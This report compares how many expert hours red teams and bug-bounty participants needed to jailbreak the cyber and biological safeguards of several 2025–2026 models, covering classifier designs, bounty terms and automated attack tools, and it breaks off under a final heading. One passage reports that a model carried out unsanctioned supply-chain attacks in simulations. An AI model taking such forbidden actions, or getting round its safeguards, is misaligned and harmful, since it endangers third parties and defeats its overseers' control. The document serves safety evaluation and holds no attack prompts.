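OpenAI had other teams attack ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and published the hours some of them spent. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the defences but not all. It concluded that the product seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. AISI had found seven universal jailbreaks on earlier versions, but it had more inside information and several rounds in which to use it. The two results don't contradict each other, given these differences, but together they show that one good team's failure to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours is weak evidence that experts can't find one.

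Sixteen experienced red teamers with doctorates in fields relevant to biosafety also attacked ChatGPT Agent. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many submissions fell into each group. OpenAI set the thresholds and the policy, and made the final decisions itself.

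OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that GPT-5 held up somewhat better than o3 in a direct comparison. Red teamers with or working towards doctorates tried to produce harmful conversations with both models, and they judged GPT-5's safer in 60% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval about 53% to 67%). In a second exercise, testers tried to get the most complete answers they could on ten weapons-related rubrics. The two models scored fairly similarly, with o3 often disclosing slightly more. Both exercises measured the content of the conversations, not how long a jailbreak took, so the models could still differ greatly in the expert hours needed to jailbreak them.

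FAR.AI then spent 80 hours in one week on GPT-5. It found a possible way past the whole monitoring system, but the resulting answers were substantially worse. It did not find a jailbreak that evaded every layer and still gave high-quality answers. If compliance alone were the standard, the same result might have counted as a successful jailbreak within 80 hours.

OpenAI also hired 19 people with biology doctorates to look for jailbreaks through GPT-5's API. Over ten days, they shared their findings in a common chat channel and reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work, which OpenAI calculates as about 8.2 hours per report. This average is not directly comparable with AISI's seven hours for its later system, because a report did not have to describe a universal or useful jailbreak. Only three of the 46 contained specific, actionable information that OpenAI considered practically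 useful for developing a biological weapon, or about one for every 127 hours of work. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three, so by its account the testers found no useful jailbreak of the full system.

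## Expert tests of the models released in 2026

The best-known expert timings from 2024 and 2025 concern biology, but most of the results published in 2026 concern cyberattacks, where a jailbreak usually has to keep working for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that serious help with hacking is agentic, meaning that the model works through dozens or hundreds of steps with tools such as a command line. Testers of cyber safeguards therefore check both whether a jailbreak gets forbidden answers in a single exchange and whether it keeps working throughout a long task.

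The models also got better at cyberattacks during the year, so a jailbreak that left their abilities intact would have been more useful to a criminal. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, completed it in two of ten attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models that OpenAI released in July, completed it in seven. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access and somebody had told it to attack. The simulated network is smaller and simpler than a real company's, and nobody defends it.

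### GPT-5.5: six hours and an unverified fix

AISI needed six hours of expert red teaming to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI also announced the jailbreak. Unlike the two timings in AISI's trends report, the six-hour figure is for a named product.

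Success on every request is a demanding standard for a jailbreak's breadth. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests there were, how often the jailbreak worked on each, or how good the answers were. It also doesn't say what AISI's testers could see or whether they started from an older attack. Six hours is close to the seven hours that AISI reported in 2025 for its harder biological test, but the two tests had different subjects and standards, so the small drop isn't evidence that safeguards got weaker.

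OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI gave it was misconfigured. GPT-5.5 therefore went on sale without AISI's confirmation that the updates stopped its jailbreak, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

Other outside experts red-teamed the cyber safeguards with requests chosen to be at the boundary of what OpenAI's policy forbids, sometimes in long agentic tasks. They confirmed that later configurations resisted jailbreak strategies that had worked before. At launch, the safeguards blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from these campaigns. OpenAI doesn't name these testers or report how many hours they worked or how many jailbreaks they found.

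In the biological campaigns, experts could, with sustained effort, get the model itself to give answers it should have refused, but the classifier that reviews answers identified the high-priority jailbreaks. The launch configuration blocked the high-severity jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified.

In both subjects, OpenAI's assurance covers only attacks it already knew about.

### Claude Fable 5: answers within hours, long tasks only in part

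In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers to stop dangerous uses in cybersecurity and biology. In most of Anthropic's products, a request that triggers Fable 5's classifiers goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker the abilities Anthropic reserved for its partners. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

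Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the tasks behind most of its cyber red teaming, which included exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. Some tasks took a few tool uses and others took long interactions. Anthropic made them easy enough that somewhat older Claude models could usually complete them, so if an attacker failed, the cause was probably the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. Anthropic gave outside firms some of these tasks and access to either Fable 5 or a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, and asked the firms to complete whole chains of tasks.

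Anthropic also wrote that it did not think the classifiers were perfect but expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top red teamers. This prediction is more useful than a general statement that jailbreaks are difficult, because a test can contradict it.

AISI attacked the launch version of the cyber safeguards using manual and automated methods, along with probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its red teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where it sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably. AISI was still testing when Anthropic published the card.

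Anthropic's prediction therefore held for complete long tasks, at least up to that point, but the safeguards against single questions failed much sooner. One likely reason is that a long task gives the classifiers many chances to flag it. Anthropic ran Fable 5 without any jailbreak on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. A jailbreak for this kind of work has to avoid detection on every turn.

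Press coverage of the launch was simpler. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours red teaming the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* puts outside red teaming and bug bounties at more than 1,000 hours, and presents AISI's early progress as supporting the critics.

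The statement about universal jailbreaks is consistent with AISI's findings, because Anthropic uses the term only for attacks that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every request, including agentic ones, while its jailbreak of Fable 5 was still unreliable on long tasks. If AISI had used a looser standard that counted only answers to single questions, it might have recorded a jailbreak of Fable 5 within a few hours. AISI's few hours are also better evidence of what a skilled team could do than a large total pooled across many testers.

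The argument over what counts as a jailbreak continued after Fable 5's release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outsider soon claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

### GPT-5.6: a new jailbreak in every round

OpenAI said it tested the GPT-5.6 models, released on 9 July, more intensively than those in any earlier launch. Sol had new classifiers that monitored the model's internal activity, and its cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. AISI's experts still got past these safeguards quickly.

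Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the system. AISI found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards in every round up to launch. According to OpenAI, these were "often developed within hours". Some supported long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. AISI had not achieved this reliably with Fable 5 a month earlier. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive hacking.

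AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and saw in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider without this information would probably need longer to find a jailbreak.

The repeated breaks are still more informative than a single timing. Each round tested a system that OpenAI had just improved in response to the last one, and AISI jailbroke it again. This suggests that the fixes removed particular vulnerabilities without making the next one very hard to find. AISI's growing knowledge of the system may hide some of the progress. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of rounds or the hours each one took, and "often" allows for some jailbreaks that took much longer.

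By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI planned to keep working with AISI after launch, including on more tests of GPT-5.6.

Four private organisations attacked the same models for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI gave them a special connection that behaved like the finished product. Like AISI, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels as they worked. OpenAI called this level of access unprecedented. The organisations looked for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. An attack first had to produce prohibited content on several examples, which testers graded with rubrics for each subject. OpenAI then tried the attacks on longer hacking benchmarks, because it most wanted to block attacks that worked over many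 steps.

OpenAI says that it mitigated everything these four private organisations found before launch. It doesn't report how many jailbreaks they found, how serious these were or how many hours the work took. A month of testing by four organisations could mean a few dozen hours of expert time or several thousand. Fixing every reported problem also doesn't show that no others remain. On the same day that OpenAI reported these fixes, it published AISI's expectation of more jailbreaks like the ones AISI had already found.

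On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The new models themselves refused jailbreak attempts more often, so AISI's results don't apply to them directly, but they are still evidence about the design of the safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra: no qualifying jailbreak from outside

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Jailbreaking Astra could therefore do more damage than jailbreaking any earlier OpenAI model.

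Four private organisations with grey-box access combined human experts and automated methods to search for a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but none found one. To qualify, a jailbreak had to achieve coverage gain and leave the model able to do the forbidden tasks well.

This is a better result than the one for GPT-5.6, whose private testers reported findings that OpenAI had to fix. Astra's safeguards had improved, especially the model's own training to resist jailbreaks. But the tests had also changed. An attack on GPT-5.6 could pass the first check by producing prohibited content on several examples, while the criteria for Astra also included how much ability the jailbroken model had lost. Astra's testers may also have seen less of the system. OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions for Astra, but not access to the monitor's reasoning, which GPT-5.6's testers could read.

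OpenAI doesn't report how long the four organisations spent on Astra, which is the most important missing number. The result in the card would be no qualifying jailbreak whether the testers had failed after 20 hours or 2,000. OpenAI also doesn't say whether they found attacks that fell short of the criteria, such as ones that worked on some requests but damaged the model's performance.

OpenAI's own red teamers found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with developing exploits, but only when they searched for new methods. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of established attacks produced an exploit that counted on ExploitBench. The previously reported jailbreaks presumably included the ones AISI found in GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had said that it would check all the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods. OpenAI added mitigations for the new jailbreaks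 and was still testing those mitigations against new attacks when it published the card.

The internal team had more privileged access than the private organisations and ran large automated searches. Its success shows that jailbreaks of Astra existed during testing, even though four experienced outside groups had not found one that qualified. OpenAI doesn't say whether the outside groups attacked Astra before or after it had dealt with the jailbreaks its own search found. If the outside groups attacked it afterwards, they faced a harder target than the internal team.

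On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI said its latest internal red-teaming systems were still running a new wave of attacks. It had already delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test the protections. It also kept a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks.

SecureBio ran a different kind of outside test, which measured how Astra's biological safeguards handled harmful and harmless requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These figures are useful for judging how the safeguards respond when a user simply asks, but they don't measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. SecureBio had also noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers a model does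 give can vary a lot in risk.

The Astra card's coverage of jailbreaks includes no result from AISI, although OpenAI had published AISI results for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI's blog also had no post on Astra's safeguards by 25 November 2026. Its only post about the model, from 28 September, reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That finding doesn't show how easily a user could jailbreak Astra.

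Without a result from AISI, it is hard to tell how much Astra improves on earlier models. AISI broke GPT-5.5 in six hours and GPT-5.6 in every round, so if it had failed to break Astra, or had taken much longer, that would have been strong evidence of improvement. The four private organisations' result is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't published how many hours they spent, and because AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after their work on it.

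### Claude Fable 5.1: 74 hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra and published more detail about its outside testers. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives its longest description to Trajectory Labs, a firm that spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce, inside a sealed test environment, an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. Trajectory Labs did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It also found no universal jailbreak, so the time it would have needed to find one is known only to be more than about 74 hours.

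The firm reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts and judged that one was permitted work, because the model had found and fixed a vulnerability. In the other ten, it judged that the red teamers had asked for help that its policy allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1, though it reports no test of this.

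Anthropic counted no breaks by Trajectory Labs, defining a break as a case where the safeguards let through something the policy forbids. There were four if a break means that the attacker finished with a working exploit after getting help from Fable 5.1. The first definition is reasonable for judging classifiers, which can only enforce the policy they have. The second is closer to what a victim would care about, but it would also count help that an attacker could have got from almost any model.

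Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, which builds automated red-teaming tools, ran its attack tool on 24 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities. The tool got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic's policy permits, but it got no working exploits. Gray Swan also tried 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information on two questions, both from the second group. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours either firm spent.

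Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Some answers that Anthropic now permits might therefore have counted as jailbreaks three months earlier. Because the new policy blocks less, testers have fewer ways to break it, so finding no jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 wouldn't by itself show that its classifiers are stronger than Fable 5's.

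Anthropic also states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, another of its 2026 models. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to obtain and easy to turn into an attack on a very capable model. A jailbreak can fall well short of this and still expose a serious weakness, as when AISI's jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer questions about offensive hacking within hours. A universal jailbreak that AISI kept confidential would score zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, so it might not count as critical however well it worked.

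Anthropic's account of how it tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards doesn't include any results from AISI, and AISI had not published a blog post on the safeguards by late November.

### The results side by side

The table covers outside attempts to jailbreak the cyber safeguards of these five releases. "Not given" means the developer's account of the test doesn't include that detail.

| Model and launch | Tester | Access | Time spent | Result | Position at launch |
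|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | AISI | Not given | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak on every request supplied, including agentic ones | OpenAI updated the safeguards; AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.5, April | Unnamed expert red teamers | Not given | Not given | High-severity jailbreaks, number not given | Safeguards blocked all the verified ones |
| Claude Fable 5, June | AISI | Launch version of the safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some agentic steps; no reliable long tasks | AISI was still testing |
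| GPT-5.6, July | AISI | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, live classifier labels | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some supporting long agentic tasks | OpenAI had worked to mitigate those reported; AISI expected similar ones |
| GPT-5.6, July | Four private organisations | Monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | More than a month; hours not given | Findings, number not given | OpenAI mitigated all of them |
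| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Trajectory Labs | Not given | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak; four exploits completed with a second model's help | Anthropic judged the model's help to be within policy |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 10a Labs | Not given | Not given; over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could weaponize | Nothing to fix |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Gray Swan, automated | Not given | Not given | No working exploits; useful answers to 2 of 200 questions | No fix reported |
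| GPT-6 Astra, September | Four private organisations | Feedback on which stage blocked an attempt | Not given | No jailbreak that met the criteria | OpenAI had added mitigations for jailbreaks from its own search |

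## Public bounty programmes and the hours they absorb

AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, and Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1. Bounty programmes report totals in the thousands of hours, and participants decide for themselves how long to keep trying. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) says that a company running a bounty may hear about flaws it missed, and that hackers have an incentive to report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

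A bounty total is the combined time of everyone who took part, including people who gave up after one evening, and it may include time spent after somebody had won. AISI's six hours, by contrast, is how long its experts took to get a jailbreak.

### Two months against a prototype

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. It ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied for the 405 places. Sharma and colleagues, who published the results in January 2025, estimate that 183 participants became active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers.

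The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two prototype classifiers, one screening users' messages and the other screening the model's responses. Participants had about two months to find a single method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid more for methods that got more of the questions answered.

Participants submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject. None of the jailbreaks in the other 85 got answers to all ten questions, even at the lower of the two standards of detail. The researchers also pooled each participant's reports, since a real attacker could combine several methods. Even then, the most successful participant got answers to only six questions at the stricter standard. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, presumably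 almost all for partial results.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it far too strict to sell. Classifiers that block nearly half of all requests will stop many jailbreaks along with the harmless requests, so the result is weak evidence about the looser classifiers that Anthropic could put in a product. Sharma and colleagues list the refusal rate among the study's limitations. They also built an improved version covering the same subjects, which refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the old attacks, but participants had no chance to attack it directly.

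### How chat logs became 4,720 hours

Sharma and colleagues divided the log into intervals and counted a participant as working for the whole of any interval in which they sent a query, so the total depends on how long the intervals are. If someone sends queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:40, five-minute intervals give ten minutes of work and half-hour intervals give an hour.

They set the length to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey partway through the programme. Each respondent received $50 regardless of the hours they reported. Applying that length to everyone's logs gave the mean of 4,720 hours.

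The bucket length would have been somewhat different with a different 69 people. Sharma and colleagues measured this with a bootstrap, drawing 100,000 random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and redoing the calculation for each. The spread of the results measures how much the estimate depends on who happened to answer, but not how well the bucket rule predicts hours.

They therefore tested the rule on people it had not been fitted to. They split the 69 respondents into groups of 45 and 24 a thousand times, each time fitting the bucket length to the larger group and predicting the total for the smaller one. An ordinary 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the bootstrap results, would have been much too narrow. To contain the reported total in 90% of the splits, the interval had to leave out only about the lowest and highest 0.05%. For the whole programme,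 this wider interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

Even this interval doesn't account for exaggeration, because the calibration compares predictions with reported hours rather than actual hours. If respondents overstated their hours by a quarter, the mean would fall to about 3,800 and the lower end to about 2,600. Sharma and colleagues warn of such an overestimate but don't try to correct for it. They did check for scripts, which can send queries when nobody is working. Excluding queries that arrived much faster than anyone typed by hand changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

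The January 2025 version of the paper gives both "over 3,000" hours, in its abstract, and 4,720 hours, so neither total is an update of the other. A third figure, 3,700 hours, comes from a separate event with a different outcome.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

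For the first five days of Anthropic's contest, nobody passed all eight questions. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline, partly because it had to be changed substantially for some of the questions. The other two had detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for two who hadn't qualified for the advertised ones.

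Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly 11 hours per participant. The number of people who passed the first level was also 339, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who tried it and failed. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the winners needed, which would be the figure most comparable to AISI's.

The February participants succeeded in about as many hours as participants in the 2024 programme had spent without success, but several conditions had changed. The February group faced eight questions on one subject, instead of ten questions across four. An automatic grader immediately told them whether an answer had enough detail, whereas participants in 2024 were mostly allowed one retry per report. The classifiers may also have been less strict, since Anthropic had been working to reduce refusals.

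Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants had a grader, which a criminal would not have, and because the classifiers stayed unchanged all week. In a live product, Anthropic could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and fix the weaknesses they found. Both points are fair, but the first applies only to attackers who can't judge an answer themselves. The grader also made mistakes, mainly by refusing to grade some submissions, though Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of them.

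### Cheaper classifiers, fewer refusals

Anthropic used the bounty format again for later systems. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). When that programme ended, participants moved to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues compare bounty results for four systems in their January 2026 paper. The first had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, as in the 2024 programme. The second used an "exchange classifier", which checks each reply together with the request that led to it. In the third, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed anything suspicious to a larger one. The fourth, which Anthropic calls production-grade, replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads the protected model's activations. The model computes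 these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Time finders reported | Running cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average, for the four that worked on all eight questions | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours, for the one that worked on all eight | 150 | 0.038% |
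| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production-grade system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, mainly because only about 5.5% of traffic reaches its more compute-intensive second stage. It flags one request in 2,000, slightly more than the two systems before it but far fewer than the 2024 prototype. Anthropic measured this rate over a month in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier checks real traffic without blocking it. Some of the flagged requests must have been harmful, so needless refusals would be rarer still.

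The evidence that the last system is also harder to break is much weaker. At the first system's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average. If each query had the same independent chance of success, testers would find at most one about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage system's rate, that would happen nearly half the time. The tests also differed. The four systems protected three different Claude models, and before the third test Anthropic replaced half of the questions and raised the top reward to $35,000.

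The times that finders reported are the closest thing in a bounty to AISI's expert hours. They suggest that a capable outsider who succeeded usually needed several working days. But participants estimated these times themselves, and the averages exclude anyone who gave up, even after 150 hours, so they understate how long a typical participant would have needed.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025, when *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) set out the terms of the first. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) followed in September with almost the same terms, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) followed in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme that began with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026).

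| Announced | Product | Questions | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 for one universal prompt; $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000 for one universal prompt |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not given | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |

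In every round, OpenAI could also pay smaller amounts for partial successes. The non-disclosure agreement in the first three rounds covered participants' prompts and findings, the model's replies and all communications.

The standard for the main prize was harder to meet than AISI's in some ways. A single prompt had to work on every question from a new chat and, from the GPT-5 round on, avoid triggering moderation. An attacker who got the answers through a series of messages, or with a different prompt for each question, would not have met this standard. In 2025 the second prize rewarded people who needed several prompts. OpenAI dropped that prize in the GPT-5.5 terms and left any award for such attacks to its own discretion.

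OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a winner, a number of participants or a total of hours for any of these rounds. In April, it promised the $25,000 to the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and on 9 July it doubled the reward. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives the testing period as 28 April to 27 July, so less than three weeks were left. Doubling the reward would have been odd if somebody had already won, although OpenAI might have decided to pay more than once. Even if nobody won, it is unclear whether ten people tried or a thousand.

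*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same difficulty in a separate OpenAI bounty that covers harmful behaviour by AI agents and excludes most jailbreaks. It notes that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports since July 2025, with a recent average payment of $250. The post considers robust systems the most likely explanation, but low awareness of the programme or a reluctance to pay could also explain the figures. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why it rejected others.

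### Fable 5 and the jailbreaks nobody asked for

Participants in Anthropic's bounty for Claude Fable 5 spent more than 1,000 hours on it before the model's launch on 9 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. Three days after launch, the US government restricted the model because of a bypass found by researchers at Amazon. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, examined the bypass and found it easy.

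The two results are compatible because the Amazon method was narrow, and a bounty for universal jailbreaks gave people little reason to look for narrow ones. The method got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic classed the bypass as a minor breach of its safety margin and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding.

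0DIN, a company that keeps a collection of known jailbreaks, found that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) does not make clear what counted as working, so the results could be anything from rude replies to useful exploits. The drop from 130 to 11 still counts in Anthropic's favour if 0DIN applied the same standard to each model.

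Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had raised the problem a year earlier. He was disappointed that Anthropic's 2024 programme aimed for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial results and published how many questions each report had answered, so his objection applies more to the programme's stated goal than to its data. Anthropic has since moved further from what he wanted, with Cunningham and colleagues raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cutting those for attacks that answered fewer questions. This emphasis suits safeguards against biological weapons better than those against hacking, and Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for Fable 5 accepts any potential cyber jailbreak.

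### Who spends the hours

Anthropic paid $95,000 in its 2024 programme, or about $20 for each of the 4,720 hours. The February demonstration worked out at about $15 an hour, and nearly everybody earned nothing. A professional who can charge several times as much has little financial reason to spend weeks on such a challenge unless they expect to win. Bounties therefore tend to attract people who are confident, curious or short of better-paid work, and it is hard to know how they compare with a criminal group or a state. Raising the prize should give professionals more reason to take part. A one-in-twenty chance at $25,000 for 40 hours of work is worth about $31 an hour, and OpenAI's increase to $50,000 doubles that.

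Many of the hours also come from people who were unlikely to succeed. Of the 339 people who passed the first level of the demonstration, about one in a hundred passed the last. In the 2024 programme, about 16% of a sample of prompts got a passing answer even from a model without safeguards. Some of the rest were probably early experiments, but an hour spent on prompts that would fail without safeguards barely tests the safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues tried the same sample on a model with refusal training, about 14% succeeded without classifiers and 0.5% with both classifiers switched on. That comparison is better evidence for the classifiers than the hours are, because it holds the attackers' skill constant.

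Competition leads participants to duplicate work. OpenAI offered its $25,000 main prize to the first person to succeed, so anyone who shared a promising idea risked losing the money to whoever finished it. If a hundred people each spend ten hours ruling out the same approach, the organisers will count 1,000 hours. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 for OpenAI pooled their findings in a chat channel, so one person's dead end could save the others time. One bounty participant in several hundred may have an idea that a small team would never try, but only experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage system.

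Confidentiality agreements discourage some people from signing up. Academics need to publish, and many hobbyists post jailbreaks online for fun or reputation, so an agreement never to discuss their work takes away most of what they wanted from it. Vetting excludes others, and the Effective Altruism Forum post suggests a test environment where people without a track record could prove themselves. It also recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, to show newcomers what is worth their time.

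People who don't join a bounty programme may publish their findings instead. One person did so soon after Fable 5's release, claiming to have jailbroken it. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A bounty with an agreed set of questions would have made the dispute easier to settle.

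Other people who find a jailbreak may sell it. A prize of $25,000 or $50,000 competes with whatever a criminal buyer would offer, and no public figures exist for that price. Anthropic evidently takes this possibility seriously, because it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Since May 2025 it has also accepted reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people come across on social media and other public sites. A jailbreak that its finder keeps private or sells won't appear in a bounty's results, even if the finder took part and the programme logged their hours.

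## Automated search and the price of a jailbreak

Most jailbreak attempts in a bounty fail, and participants spend many of their hours writing and sending them. Software can now do much of that work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives the usual reasons for automating it: manual red teaming needs skilled people and long preparation, and it can miss some kinds of attack.

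*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that runs attacks from instructions in ordinary language. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with a success rate of about 85%. The paper estimates that this kind of exercise takes weeks with older tools, mostly because testers have to connect the software themselves. The time saved comes from the tools alone, since the target is no weaker. AISI showed in February 2026 that automation can also find universal jailbreaks against strongly defended systems.

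Better tools therefore distort comparisons of expert hours across years, just as growing skill does. A tester in 2026 might be able to try ten times as many attacks in an hour as a tester in 2023. In that case, the safeguards may have improved even if the time needed to jailbreak a model has fallen from six hours to three.

Computing time and money account for automated work that a tester's recorded hours leave out. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's paper on its automated attacker, reports that attackers succeed more often when they can query the target more times, so more computing makes attacks more effective. But these measures also change over time, because a better attacking model achieves more per GPU-hour, just as a better-equipped tester achieves more per working hour.

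### What FAR.AI tested

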